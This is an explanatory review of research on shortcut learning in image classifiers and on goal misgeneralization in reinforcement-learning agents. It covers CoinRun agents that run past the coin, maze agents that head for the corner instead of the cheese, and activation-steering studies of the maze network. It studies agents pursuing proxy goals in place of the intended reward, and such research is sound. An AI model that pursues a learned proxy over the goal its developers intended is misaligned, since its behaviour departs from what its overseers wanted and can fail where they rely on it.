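The example changes if position sometimes disagrees with the label. Suppose it matches in a share α of the training examples, while content always matches. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) gives a condition under which the misleading feature dominates in such a linear model:

β_s(2α − 1) > β_c,

where β_s is the strength of the misleading feature and β_c that of the intended one. With weights that start at zero, the two sides are the initial growth rates of the two weights. For strengths of 3 and 1, the condition holds when position matches the label in more than two thirds of the examples.

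With α = 0.9, the weight for position thus starts out growing 2.4 times as fast as the weight for content. The model gets the conflicting examples wrong at first, but these errors slowly push the weight for position back towards zero. With the same step size of 0.05, the model classifies conflicting examples correctly from the 32nd step on. When position matches perfectly, this correction never occurs.

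Kasetty, Nishikawa-Toomey and Sridhar (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, describe a similar trade-off in terms of code length. They treat learning as finding the shortest description of the labels, counting both the rule and the errors it leaves. Suppose a location rule takes 100 bits to describe and leaves errors that take another 0.1 bits per example, while a content rule takes 1,000 bits and leaves no errors. The location rule gives the shorter total description up to 9,000 examples, and the content rule does beyond that. If the location rule also leaves no errors, it gives the shorter description for any number of examples. Kasetty and colleagues found that neural networks moved between features in the predicted order on a partly synthetic benchmark.

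### What the linear example leaves out

The example assumes feature strengths of 3 and 1. A deep network computes its features from pixels or tokens, so the strengths of those features depend on the architecture and change during training.

Using several layers can also widen the gap between position and content. Suppose each feature passes through two weights in a row instead of one, all four weights start at 0.01, and training takes very small steps. Each weight now grows in proportion to both the feature's strength and the other weight on its path, so an early lead compounds. By the time the output reaches 1, position contributes about 0.9985 and content 0.0015, a ratio of roughly 670 to 1.

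Classifiers usually train with cross-entropy, an error measure whose gradient shrinks as the network becomes more confident in the right answer. If m is the score in favour of the correct one of two classes, the gradient is proportional to

1 / (1 + eᵐ).

This is 0.5 at m = 0 but 0.0067 at m = 5, so once position alone has raised the score to 5, the weights for content receive about a seventy-fifth of the original signal. *Gradient Starvation* (2020) demonstrated the effect with a two-layer network and points in a plane. When a small shift of the points let the horizontal coordinate alone separate the classes, the network largely ignored the vertical one. Longer training, common forms of regularisation and a switch to Adam did not change this.

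More recently, Vasudeva, Lee and colleagues found a larger benefit from Adam in *The Rich and the Simple* (2025). They proved that, on one artificial dataset, gradient descent learns to use a single feature, whereas a simplified version of Adam learns to use two. In their experiments, Adam also did better than ordinary stochastic gradient descent on six benchmarks with misleading features. But Adam does not guarantee that a network will avoid such features, since the fully connected network that classified stars and moons by location was trained with Adam.

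### Availability against predictiveness

In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) split a feature's "strength" into predictiveness, which is how reliably the feature indicates the label, and availability, which is how easily the network can extract it from the input. They built artificial datasets with two features, varied both properties independently, and compared each trained network with the statistically best classifier for the same data. The comparison matters because even the best classifier makes some use of a less reliable feature if it adds information.

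When both features predicted the correct label 90% of the time, networks relied more on the more available one. If the difference in availability was large enough, they could rely more on the less predictive feature. In one series of tests, the shortcut predicted the correct label 85% of the time but had 64 times the scale of the intended feature, and networks with more layers were more biased towards it. Networks with nonlinear activation functions were more biased than linear ones.

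For very wide networks with one nonlinear hidden layer, Hermann and colleagues derived an approximate rule: the network is more sensitive to whichever feature has the larger product

a · μ,

where a is the feature's scale and μ measures how far apart the two classes lie on it. An accuracy of 90% corresponds to μ = 1.28 and one of 85% to μ = 1.04. The less reliable feature therefore needs only about 1.24 times the scale of the other to overtake it. The rule predicts which feature has more influence, not how much more.

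Linear models were nearly unbiased in these experiments because both features were imperfect and disagreed on some examples, so the data favoured one particular combination of weights. The 9:1 ratio above came from a linear example in which the data left that choice open. That example therefore doesn't explain why deep networks prefer an available feature even when the data favours a different weighting.

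That preference also appears in images. Hermann and colleagues trained ResNet-18 on pictures of a circle and a square whose colours indicated the label. The network relied too much on the larger shape, even when its colour was the less reliable clue. Both shapes appeared at random locations, so the experiment shows how availability affects learning in general, but not how available location is. *Low-Frequency Shortcuts in Texture-Driven Visual Learning* (2026) reports a similar result for textures, where networks learned from a few coarse patterns even though the many fine ones predicted the label better.

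### How available is position?

*DiagViB-6* (Eulig, Saranrittichai and colleagues, 2021) compared position with other visual features. Its images showed a handwritten digit that varied in position, hue, lightness, size, shape and texture. A network had to name one of these properties, with three possible answers. In training, a second property matched the answer perfectly, but in the test images it no longer did. ResNet-18 used position as a shortcut when it had to name any of the other five properties, but used none of them as a shortcut when it had to name position.

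The next table gives ResNet-18's accuracy on images that break the match, for whichever second property misled the network most. The first column of results is for training with no correlation between properties, and the last is for training in which 5% of examples broke the match.

| Property to name | No correlation | Perfect match | 5% exceptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position | 100% | 99% | 100% |
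| Hue | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| Lightness | 99% | 31% | 85% |
| Size | 99% | 0% | 89% |
| Shape | 100% | 0% | 98% |
| Texture | 62% | 0% | 35% |

A few exceptions had a large effect, as in the linear example with an imperfect match. But they had to involve the class itself. In another test, two of the three classes appeared with varied values of the second property, while the third always appeared with the same value. For most properties, the networks did no better on the third class than if all three had been perfectly matched. This suggests that seeing the digits 3 and 4 in several places would not teach a network to recognise a 2 outside its usual place.

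The ranking of features can vary. Eulig and colleagues chose positions that were far apart and easy to distinguish, and they caution that their choice of values affects which property a network uses. Earlier training also affects the ranking. A ResNet-50 whose convolutional layers were pretrained on ImageNet and then frozen used position as a shortcut less often. When the task was to identify position, it used hue as a shortcut instead, which a ResNet-50 trained from scratch did not do.

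A network's architecture also affects how easily it can use position. In *Shortcut Learning Susceptibility in Vision Classifiers*, Suhail and Sethi (2025) added a white patch of 4 by 4 pixels to every training image, at a location that depended on the class. When they tested the networks without the patch, vision transformers lost the most accuracy on all four datasets, followed by fully connected networks and then convolutional networks. This order fits the fact that convolutional networks get position only indirectly. Higher learning rates and longer training increased the drop. But removing the patch also produces images unlike any in training, so the drop may not measure reliance on location alone.

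### The Red-Green experiment

Kayhan and van Gemert's test with red and green blocks is the clearest evidence that access to position determines whether a classifier uses it. The task was about the blocks' left-right order, but their vertical position also predicted the label. Each block measured 4 by 4 pixels, on a black image of 32 by 32. In training, the blocks averaged about 8 pixels from the top edge if red was on the left, and about 8 pixels from the bottom edge if green was on the left.

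The network had four convolutional layers and global max pooling. The researchers trained it on 2,000 images with each of four ways of handling the border, and repeated every run ten times from different starting weights. They tested it on 1,000 images with the same arrangement of heights, and then on copies that were identical except that the two classes had swapped heights.

| Convolution and padding | Same heights as in training | Heights swapped |
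|---|---|---|
| Valid, no padding | 100.0% | 0.2% |
| Same, zero padding | 99.8% | 8.4% |
| Same, circular padding | 73.7% | 73.7% |
| Full, zero padding | 89.7% | 89.7% |

With only two classes, every wrong answer on the swapped images is the answer you would get from height alone. The unpadded network therefore followed height on 99.8% of them, and the network with ordinary zero padding on 91.6%. The other two networks, the only ones whose convolutions apply the whole filter to every pixel, scored the same on both sets, so the change in height did not affect their accuracy.

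This is close to a direct causal test because the two test sets differ only in height, so nothing else can explain the drop from 99.8% to 8.4%. All four networks trained on the same images, with the same link between height and class, but that link misled only the networks whose border handling gave them a usable signal of height. This supports the first of the three conditions, that a correlation in the data isn't enough if the network can't use it.

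The comparison between networks is harder to interpret than the one between test sets, because border handling changes other things too. Circular padding joins the left and right edges, so each block lies both to the left and to the right of the other, which may be why accuracy was only 73.7%. Full convolution still leaves the border visible in individual cells. Its equal scores show that the network did not use height here, but another network using full convolution could. The images were also tiny and artificial, and the experiment tested classifiers, not agents that pursue a place.

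On test images that resembled the training data (the first column of the table), the two networks that relied on height scored highest. A developer who compared the four designs only on such images would have chosen one of the two that failed when the heights changed.

### When location is real evidence

Kayhan and van Gemert argue that a network should use location where it truly distinguishes the classes. Suppose a patch of plain blue is equally likely to be sky or water, but nine out of ten such patches near the top of a photograph are sky. A classifier that uses only colour would be right about half of all such patches, and one that also uses height would be right about 90% of those near the top.

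The same rule fails when the correlation no longer holds. In pictures from a drone camera pointed down at a coastline, perhaps only one in ten blue patches near the top is sky, so the classifier would label 10% of them correctly. Whether the rule counts as a shortcut depends on where people will use the network and what they want it to do, and the training images don't specify either.

Ignoring the weaker feature can even help. *Gradient Starvation* points out that if the dominant feature stays reliable, a network that learns little else is less likely to overfit to accidental details of its training examples. If a photographer or level designer always happened to put an object in one corner, relying on its place causes errors only once somebody moves it.

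## What do agents learn to pursue when the reward always sits in the same place?

Agents trained with the reward in a fixed place often keep their skills when it moves, but head for its old location or keep moving in the direction that used to lead there. The main evidence is Langosco and colleagues' 2022 study of agents in mazes and in CoinRun, a platform game. Other teams have since reproduced both results with their own agents. Exactly what these agents pursue is harder to establish, because "move right", "go to the wall" and "go to the corner" can all produce the same path in training.

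### Skilled play without reward

When Langosco and colleagues changed the contrast of a CoinRun agent's input images, the agent stopped playing competently, a capability failure. When they moved the coin instead, the agent still got past enemies and obstacles but kept running without collecting the coin, which is goal misgeneralization.

Langosco and colleagues give two necessary conditions for goal misgeneralization. First, the training levels must vary enough for the agent to learn skills that also work in new levels, because otherwise it may just memorise a sequence of moves. Second, a proxy must match the reward in training but not in the new environment. CoinRun met both conditions, because the obstacles changed from level to level while the coin stayed at the right end. These conditions don't determine which rule the agent learns. The first version of the study, *Objective Robustness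 in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Koch, Langosco and colleagues, 2021), predicted that agents would favour proxies that are simpler or easier to predict than the true reward, or that give reward more often.

*Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026) describes an agent that did not meet the first condition. It trained on a small grid in which the goal was always in the top right corner and the lava never moved. Its policy was a decision tree, so its rules were readable, and they worked only for that layout. When the goal or the lava moved, the agent got stuck. The paper calls this goal misgeneralization, but under Langosco and colleagues' definition it is a capability failure, because the stuck agent was not competently pursuing any goal.

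### Running past the coin

CoinRun belongs to Procgen, a collection of games that generate their levels automatically. The agent starts at the left end of a level and earns a reward for reaching the coin at the right end. Koch and colleagues trained the agent on 100,000 levels for 200 million steps with PPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm. Its network, a version of the Impala-CNN, received one image at a time and had no memory of earlier ones.

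For the test, they generated new levels and put the coin at a random place within reach. The agent generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level, though it sometimes hit the coin by accident. A CoinRun agent that another team had trained and published behaved the same way in the modified levels.

Such accidents make the agent's score hard to interpret, because an agent can earn the reward for touching the coin without heading for it. Langosco and colleagues therefore compared their agents with a coin-blind baseline, which indicates how often an agent would collect the coin while ignoring it. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) tested the same idea in *Goal Misgeneralization* by making the coin invisible. Their agent earned almost the same reward as when the coin was visible, so it had probably been collecting moved coins only by accident.

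Random actions can earn a good deal of the reward even on ordinary levels. Keshari (2026), in *What Does a ProcGen Generalization Gap Measure?*, found that uniformly random actions averaged 3.28 points in the easy version of CoinRun. A coin is worth 10 points, so they reached it in about one level in three. Langosco and colleagues used the hard version, so this figure doesn't apply to their agents.

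Keshari also found that the same trained networks scored 5.72 when they sampled each action from their probabilities, but 3.57, indistinguishable from random play, when they always took the most probable action. These networks had trained for only 8 million steps, but the result shows that the way a researcher selects actions can make an agent with some skill look like it has none. This can make it harder to tell a failure of capability from a failure of goals.

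Unlike the original agents, Shah and colleagues' agents were trained with an algorithm called V-MPO and had a memory, so they could in principle keep track of how far they had come. These differences might have mattered, but agents trained with the coin at the end still went to the end. The results were averaged over ten training runs, each tested on 1,000 episodes. In selected videos that accompany *Goal Misgeneralization*, the agent dodges monsters, leaves the coin behind and earns nothing before time runs out.

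### Going to the corner

The maze agent usually kept going to the upper right corner after the cheese had moved. Koch and colleagues generated the mazes with Kruskal's algorithm, which leaves exactly one route between any two squares. That route was different in each new maze, so the agent could not reach the corner by replaying a fixed series of turns.

A later version of this task shows that the result doesn't depend on Procgen's images or on one particular corner. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) built mazes of 13 by 13 squares with randomly placed walls and the cheese in the top left corner. The agent received three grids of yes-or-no values instead of a picture, one each for the walls, the mouse and the cheese, so nothing else in the input looked like the cheese. Agents trained only with the cheese in the corner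 still went to the corner when the cheese was elsewhere.

In two further experiments by Koch and colleagues, agents learned wrong goals that were not places. One agent learned to find a yellow gem at random locations, and when it then had to choose between a yellow star and a red gem, it consistently went to the star. The other earned rewards for opening chests, which required keys. It trained in mazes with twice as many chests as keys, and when keys became plentiful, it went out of its way to collect all of them first. It occasionally spent the rest of an episode trying to reach the keys in its own inventory, which the game displays in the top right corner of the screen. Those keys have a location in the image but none in the maze, so the agent was confusing positions on the screen with positions in the maze.

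### How much variation breaks the link

Four experiments varied the location of the reward during training.

| Experiment | Location of the reward in training | Behaviour when the reward could be anywhere |
|---|---|---|
| CoinRun, Langosco and colleagues | At the end, but random in 2% of levels | The agent ran past the coin much less often |
| CoinRun, Shah and colleagues | Somewhere in the rightmost 20% of every level | The agent fetched the coin |
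| Maze, Langosco and colleagues | Random within a region at the corner, of size 1 to 16 | Location remained a proxy until the region was large |
| Maze, Abdel Sadek and colleagues | In the corner, but random in a share of levels | The agent favoured the corner until the share was about 10% |

When Koch and colleagues placed the coin randomly in 2% of levels in their version of the first experiment, the rate at which the agent missed the coin and went on to the end fell to about a third. The rate fell further as they raised the share of these levels towards 10%. Agents also died or got stuck more often in these tests, so some of the decline may reflect weaker play.

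In the first of the two CoinRun experiments, Langosco and colleagues moved the coin in only a few levels, but by any distance. Shah and colleagues moved it from the end of the level in about two thirds of levels, always to a point 80% or 90% of the way along. Their agent still learned to collect coins anywhere, including in the left half of the level, where it had never seen one.

In the maze, moving the cheese around near the corner was much less effective. The games' layouts may explain this. A CoinRun agent passes through the whole level on its way to the end, so the rule "move right, and take the coin if it appears" works wherever the coin is. In a maze, the similar rule "go to the corner, and take the cheese if it is nearby" works only if the cheese is near the corner or along the way. Both rules are enough to succeed in training. If this explanation is correct, a CoinRun agent that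 collects moved coins may still be moving right by default.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues proved that a few exceptions may not be enough to rule out the proxy. Suppose the return in every level lies between 0 and 1, and the cheese is away from the corner in a fraction α of the levels. An agent that always takes the best route to the corner then has an average return at most α below the maximum possible. If α = 0.01, training that stops within 0.01 of that maximum may therefore leave the corner rule in place. The proof shows that training can produce such an agent, but not that it is likely to.

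In these experiments, agents given ordinary training on randomly drawn levels learned to seek the corner unless at least about 10% of the levels were exceptions, with the cheese somewhere else. The change was gradual. In a set of mazes with the same walls but different cheese locations, agents trained on more exceptions found the cheese in more of the locations.

They also tested an object as the proxy. The cheese usually lay on a dish in training, and a 1% rate of exceptions was enough to make the agent seek the cheese rather than the dish. The dish was even more prominent than the cheese, because it appeared in six of the agent's input grids. This result might mean that location is an unusually persistent proxy, or that the training signal against the corner was weaker. Touching the dish ends the episode, whereas an agent that visits the corner first can still go on to the cheese and earn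 a somewhat smaller reward.

### What the critic values and what the actor does

Koch and colleagues' agents had two outputs, an actor and a critic, on top of a shared convolutional network. The actor gives the probability of each action. The critic estimates how much reward the agent can still expect, and training uses this estimate to measure whether an action turned out better or worse than expected. The critic doesn't choose actions, so it can learn a different proxy from the actor.

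Koch and colleagues first looked for the agent's goal in the critic, using attribution, which measures how strongly each part of an image influences an output. In ordinary levels, the coin seemed to raise the critic's estimate, but it generally stopped doing so when they moved it. In one test episode, the estimate rose far more when the right wall came into view than it ever did when the coin was visible.

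An early reader raised several objections to this analysis. The network had trained on an older version of CoinRun that looked slightly different, so the modified levels differed from the training levels in more than the coin's location. The researchers had also used the modified levels both to select the network's most important features and to measure their influence. This selection could have missed a coin feature that still affected the critic, but only weakly. Even a real decline in the coin's influence could mean either that the network detects a moved coin less well or that the critic gives less weight to a coin the network does detect. Finally, the researchers interpreted each feature by looking at the images that activated it most. Coins could be common in those images even if the feature responded to them only slightly.

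The 2022 version of the study is more cautious, concluding that the end wall appears to affect the critic's estimate more than the coin does, but that the coin may also have some effect. It relies more on interventions that changed what was at the end of the level. In a sample of 950, the critic's estimate rose at the end of the level whether or not a coin was visible. To test the actor, Langosco and colleagues made the end wall permeable, and the agent walked through it in all 114 cases.

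The critic thus responded to a landmark, while the actor kept to a direction. This difference makes sense given what each output has to predict. If the coin is worth 10 points and lies k steps away, and the agent has a probability p of surviving until then, the expected reward is

V = 10 · p · γᵏ,

where γ is the discount per step, 0.999 in these experiments. With 100 steps to go and a 70% chance of survival, V is about 6.3. With 10 steps to go and no obstacles left, it is about 9.9. The critic therefore needs some sign of how near the end is, and the wall provides one. The actor needs only the next action, and moving right is usually correct both at the start of a level and at its end.

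### Direction, landmark or place

The permeable wall lets us tell apart proxies that are indistinguishable in ordinary levels. The table shows what three simple rules predict for this test and for two others that would help distinguish the rules. In each test, the reward's old location is next to the original end wall.

| Change to the level | Move right | Go to the end wall | Go to the old location |
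|---|---|---|---|
| The end wall is permeable | Continues past the wall | Stops at the wall | Stops at the old location |
| A similar, permeable wall stands halfway | Continues past both walls | Stops halfway | Continues to the old location |
| The agent starts to the right of the end wall | Moves away from it | Turns back | Turns back |

The 114 cases match the first rule and are strong evidence that the actor was not trying to stay near the wall. But every successful training episode ended at the coin, so the agent had never learned what to do after reaching the end. It might have kept moving out of habit even if the wall had guided it there. Starting the agent on the far side of the wall would avoid this problem, because an agent seeking the wall would have to turn around.

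Koch and colleagues' description of the CoinRun agent's goal, "reach the end of the level", is therefore too specific. It fits the critic, and it fits the agent's behaviour in normal levels, where the agent cannot walk past the end. But a preference for moving right, which does not depend on absolute position, is enough to explain the actor's behaviour.

Koch and colleagues suggested that the maze agent, too, had learned a simple rule about actions. This is less convincing because, in a maze with a single route between any two squares, the way to the upper right corner often leads left or down for a while. An agent that only preferred up and right would get stuck in dead ends. To reach the corner in many different mazes, an agent has to pursue something closer to a destination.

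That destination could still be a landmark, such as the point where the top and right outer walls meet, or a place the network identifies by its coordinates in the image. The two coincide in an ordinary maze, so telling them apart requires changing what the camera shows or examining the network itself.

### Is it a goal?

Koch and colleagues use the term "behavioural objective" for what an agent appears to optimise. They attribute one to an agent if doing so helps predict its behaviour, and don't assume that the network represents the objective anywhere. The 2022 version adds a test that compares agents, which seek a goal, with "devices", Langosco and colleagues' term for fixed rules.

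For agents, the probability of a path τ is

p_agent(τ) = Σ_g w(g) ∫₀¹ p(τ | g, ε) dε,

where g runs over the possible goals, w(g) is the weight of each goal before the path is known, and ε is the probability that the agent takes a random action instead of the best one. The integral averages over all values of ε. The probability for devices has the same form, with rules in place of goals. If the reward is low and the paths are on average more probable for agents than for devices, the failure counts as goal misgeneralization.

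The result depends on what the devices can observe. In Langosco and colleagues' 20-by-20 grid, a device could see only whether the square ahead was empty, a wall, the start or the goal. Suppose a walk starts at the left edge of an open grid and goes ten squares to the right. Devices that respond to an empty square by going right would produce this walk, and they have a weight of 1/4 because there are four possible responses. The goals that would produce it are mainly the ten squares from the end of the walk to the right edge, with a combined weight of about 10/400, or 1/40. The walk is therefore roughly ten times as probable for a device as for an agent. A path with several turns is better explained by a goal, because a device responds the same way every time it sees an empty square ahead.

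By this measure, finding a corner from many starting points would count as a goal, but a preference for moving right across open ground would not. We don't know how the CoinRun agent would score, because a fair comparison would need devices that can also react to enemies and obstacles. Langosco and colleagues applied the test to paths they constructed themselves, including some that imitate the maze agent's behaviour, and not to their trained agents. The high score for those imitations shows that the measure can detect this kind of behaviour, but not that a trained network has a goal.

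Shah and colleagues define a goal more simply, as any task that the agent performs well in a given setting without further training. Unlike Langosco and colleagues, they also require the agent to be capable of the intended task in the new setting, meaning that it can learn the task quickly with a little extra training. This excludes an agent that runs past the coin because it can't reach it. Under their definition, several goals can fit the same behaviour, and none has to exist inside the network. For example, "reach the end" and "move right" are both goals of the CoinRun agent in ordinary levels.

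Behaviour can provide stronger evidence if it is consistent across many choices. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained 108 agents to find objects of a certain colour and shape in mazes, some of them with a second target after the first. They then offered each agent 276 pairs of objects, with 100 episodes per pair, and tested whether one score per object could summarise its choices. In their model, the probability of choosing A over B is

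P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(s_A − s_B)),

where s_A and s_B are the two scores. If A is one point above B and B is one point above C, the agent should choose A over B and B over C 73% of the time each, and A over C 88% of the time. Scores that Brown and Young fitted to three quarters of the data correctly predicted the more frequent choice for 89.73% of the remaining pairs.

These agents never had to choose between two such targets during training, so their consistency is evidence that they learned something more general than a memorised reaction. Their preferences still depended on the setup. Shape usually influenced their choices more than colour, whereas Koch and colleagues' agent had preferred the yellow star to the red gem. The agents also kept a preference for the first target after training on the second.

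Brown and Young varied colour and shape but not location. A comparable test for the corner-seeking agent would place the cheese at many distances from the corner and from the agent, and check whether one set of scores for the cheese and the corner predicts the agent's choices. Mini and colleagues found that this agent sometimes went to the cheese, so a single fixed destination cannot explain all its behaviour.

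## Does position leaked by the network cause these location goals?

Position leaked by the network almost certainly doesn't cause the goal learned in CoinRun, because the view moves with the agent and the agent can run right without information about where it is. Leaked position might contribute in the maze, where padding and flattening could both help the network find the upper right corner. The visible walls could also help, and experiments on the maze agent have not separated the effects of these sources.

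### What each agent sees

According to Trumpp and colleagues, the view in the Procgen game CoinRun scrolls with the agent. The agent's distance from the image border is therefore the same at the start and end of a level, so it gives no information about progress.

An agent can learn to move right without information about position. The last layer of the network gives each action a score that includes a constant, and training can raise the constant for "right". With five possible actions, a score of 3 for "right" and 0 for the others makes the agent move right 83% of the time, whatever the image shows. A perfectly translation-invariant network could also learn to do this, so removing leaked position would not by itself stop an agent from running past the coin.

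In Maze, the level stays still and the agent moves across the image, so leaked image position could work as a map coordinate.

### Where the corner lies in the image

The maze agent cannot simply be heading for one fixed point in the image, because the location of the corner depends on the size of the maze. As Mini and colleagues describe, the game lays out its mazes on a grid of 25 by 25 squares, which the network sees as an image of 64 by 64 pixels. Each square is thus 2.56 pixels wide. Smaller mazes sit in the middle of the grid, surrounded by a margin of solid wall. If a maze is n squares wide, the centre of its top right square is at

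x = 1.28 (24 + n), y = 1.28 (26 − n),

measured in pixels from the left and top edges of the image.

| Width of maze | Margin on each side | Pixels from left | Pixels from top |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 squares | 11 squares | 35 | 29 |
| 5 squares | 10 squares | 37 | 27 |
| 15 squares | 5 squares | 50 | 14 |
| 25 squares | none | 63 | 1 |

Between the smallest and the largest maze, the corner moves 28 pixels to the right, almost half the width of the image. A target at the corner of a full-size maze would lie inside solid wall in every smaller maze, and a target at the corner of a 5-by-5 maze would be near the middle of a full-size maze.

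The agent could still follow a rule that fits every size, such as "go to the reachable square that is furthest up and to the right". Suppose the network gives each open square the score x − y. The top right corner has the highest score in every maze. Moving a whole maze a pixels to the right and b pixels down adds a − b to all the scores, so their order stays the same. The rule therefore depends only on the squares' relative positions, which an ideal convolution can represent without any leak.

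Agents could more plausibly have relied on a fixed point in the task built by Abdel Sadek and colleagues. Their mazes are all the same size and fill the same part of a 15-by-15 grid, so the corner is always the same cell. But agents learned to seek the corner in both tasks, so this behaviour does not require a constant image location, although agents in the fixed-size mazes may have used one.

### A network that seeks both cheese and corner

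Langosco and colleagues trained 15 maze networks, one for each n from 1 to 15, with the cheese placed at random within the top right n by n squares. Mini and colleagues mainly studied the n = 5 network. Going to the exact corner often didn't earn this network its reward, and in the two smallest maze sizes the cheese could be anywhere. Learning about cheese was therefore more useful to it than to the n = 1 network, which never goes out of its way to get cheese, according to Turner, a member of Mini's team.

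To find out when the agent prefers the corner, Mini and colleagues ran it in 10,000 mazes. They kept the 5,239 in which the cheese was outside the top right region and the routes to the cheese and the corner split at a fork. The agent reached the cheese in 71.4% of these mazes, so always guessing "cheese" would be right that often. A simple statistical model was right 82.4% of the time using the straight-line distance from the cheese to the corner, the straight-line distance from the fork to the cheese, and the number of steps from the fork to the cheese. The agent was less likely to reach the cheese when any of these distances was larger.

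The cheese's distance from the corner mattered most. Without it, the model's accuracy fell to 75.9%, while leaving out either of the other two lowered it by less than one percentage point. Cheese far from the corner was also less attractive to the 12 other networks the researchers checked, which had regions from 3 by 3 to 15 by 15.

We would expect this pattern from flattening, because the weights for parts of the image where cheese rarely or never appeared would have had little chance to develop. But the same pattern could arise if the network responds to cheese equally well everywhere and a separate attraction to the corner sometimes outweighs that response.

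In some mazes, the agent goes to neither the cheese nor the corner. In one of Turner's examples, it settles in a dead end well below the corner. So "go to the corner" only approximately describes its second goal. A loose preference for squares further up and to the right might fit better.

### The map of the cheese

Mini and colleagues looked for a representation of the cheese's location in a layer about halfway through the network. This layer has 128 channels, each a 16-by-16 grid. The researchers inspected the channels and found 11 with positive values at the location of the cheese. When they moved the cheese, these values moved with it.

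To test whether the network uses these channels, the researchers replaced the channels' activations with ones from a different maze. When the cheese was somewhere else in that maze, the most likely action at the fork changed in 40% of 200 cases. When the cheese was in the same place, the action changed in 11%. So the channels affect the agent's choice largely by carrying the location of the cheese, but they seem to carry some other information too.

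A stricter test gave weaker results. The researchers hypothesised that the 11 channels depend only on the cheese's absolute position in the image. They measured how much the action probabilities changed, averaged over every open square of 30 mazes.

| Channels replaced | Cheese in the same place | Cheese in a random place |
|---|---|---|
| 11 cheese-tracking channels | 0.88% | 1.26% |
| 11 other channels, chosen at random | 0.60% | 0.54% |

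If the hypothesis were exactly right, the first number would be zero. Mini and colleagues acknowledge that the results are weaker than they would expect if the hypothesis were true. They also note that the average could reflect many small changes in probability or a few large ones. A large change at a single fork can redirect the agent but barely affect an average over the whole maze.

The researchers could also steer the agent by setting a single activation in one of these channels to a high value. The agent then often went to the corresponding part of the maze, as if there were cheese there. They scored this with the geometric mean of the probabilities of the steps along the direct path,

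P = (p₁ · p₂ · … · pₜ)^(1/t),

where pᵢ is the probability of the i-th step and t is the number of steps. In mazes of 13 by 13 squares, the average score was 0.647 when they changed one channel and 0.695 when they changed all 11. These are scores per step. If every step had a probability of 0.647, the agent would follow a ten-step path without a detour only 1.3% of the time. Steering worked less well for targets far from the route to the top right corner, and moving the real cheese worked better than any of the edits, so the network must have other ways of tracking it.

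These results show that the network represents the location of the cheese and acts on it, but they don't show a leak of absolute position. An ideal convolution would also produce a high value wherever the cheese is, so replacing or editing activations at certain cells works like moving the cheese in the picture. The experiments also concern the cheese, which is the intended goal, and don't show how the network finds the corner.

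Editing the network's activations helps to separate the goal of reaching the cheese from the goal of reaching the top-right corner. Mini and colleagues computed a "cheese vector" by taking the activations for a maze with cheese and subtracting those for the same maze without it. When they subtracted this vector during a run through the maze, the agent largely ignored the cheese and went towards the top right. Its attraction to the corner therefore doesn't depend on seeing cheese there.

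### The top-right vector

Turner used the same method to look for the network's representation of the corner. He compared two versions of a maze that differed only in whether an open corridor led to the extreme top right. The top-right vector is the difference between the network's activations on the two versions, in the layer that contains the cheese-tracking channels. Adding this vector made the agent more likely to go to the corner, even in mazes where the agent would otherwise have settled in a dead end. Subtracting it had almost no effect, and Turner could not explain why.

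Vectors from one maze often worked in another, but not always in the same way. In one case, the agent seemed to go up and then right without quite reaching the corner. In another, Turner added the vector from a very small maze in a larger maze, and the agent went to its middle.

The geometry above can explain this second case. The small maze was 3 by 3 squares, so its top right square is at column 14, row 12 of the 25-by-25 grid. The middle of any centred maze is at column 13, row 13, one square away diagonally. The vector seems to have drawn the agent to where the small maze's corner appeared in the image, although the larger maze has no corner there.

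A habit of moving up and right would not explain why the agent went to the middle of the maze, but this case doesn't show that the network had coordinates for the corner either. The two versions of the small maze differ only near the corner, so their activations differ mostly in the corresponding cells. Adding that difference to another maze's activations may be like drawing a corner in the middle of the picture. A network that recognises corners by their walls would then send the agent there too. This is also a single example, and Turner notes only that vectors from small mazes can cause strange paths in larger ones.

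The attraction to the corner was stronger when the reachable part of the maze extended closer to the extreme top right. The network could be responding to places near the edge of the image or to longer corridors leading up and to the right, because the comparison changed both.

### Directions before flattening

Another researcher examined the last convolutional layer of the same network, just before flattening, in two mazes that differed by a single wall. The wall determined whether the path to the cheese led up or right. One channel had high activations when the agent needed to go up, and another when it needed to go right.

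The researcher then tested the "right" channel at forks in full-size mazes, choosing cases where the channel's total activation was high. When the cheese was in the top right region, as in training, the agent went right in 98% of these cases, which was the way to the cheese. When the cheese was elsewhere, the agent still went right in 98% of cases, but this led to the cheese in only 33%. In most of the other cases, going right led to the corner. The "up" channel behaved similarly.

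The researcher tested whether the "up" channel influences behaviour by setting it to zero in 1,000 mazes with the cheese in the bottom right corner. This raised the share of mazes in which the agent found the cheese from 40% to 52%. In these mazes, the channel had often made the agent go up when it should have gone another way.

The researcher summed each channel's activations over all cells, which discards their location just as global average pooling does. The sum was still enough to predict the agent's move. So at these forks, the convolutional layers already contained the preference for the corner's direction, before flattening allowed any weight to be tied to a particular location. Flattening may still matter, because the later weights help determine what the earlier layers learn during training. The network also has many other channels, and some may depend on location in a way that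 a sum would miss.

### Padding, flattening or visible walls?

If the convolutional layers already favour the way to the corner, they must get their information from visible walls, zero padding or both. Padding can provide it only if the border's effect reaches far enough. In this type of network, each of three blocks has one convolution, one pooling step that halves the resolution, and four more convolutions. With the usual filters and pooling windows, which are three cells wide, the receptive field is 21 pixels wide after the first block, 61 after the second and 141 after the third.

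The image is only 64 pixels wide, so every cell of the last layer can receive information from all four borders. In the layer with the cheese-tracking channels, the receptive field is 45 pixels wide, and cells in roughly the central 20 pixels can't receive information from the left or right border. The last layers could therefore use padding to locate the agent in the image, but these figures give only the maximum reach and don't show that the trained network uses this information.

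The same wide receptive fields also let the network see the whole maze. In a small maze, the edge of the solid margin shows where the maze ends. A full-size maze has no margin and ends at the edge of the image, where the filters read zero padding. The padding then marks the maze's edge, so it is hard to tell whether the network is using the padding or seeing the maze's edge.

A fixed habit of moving up and right is the least likely explanation, because it would fail wherever the route leads down or left. But the agent could combine a general preference for up and right with an ability to find open paths. This would also fit the cases where it stops in a dead end.

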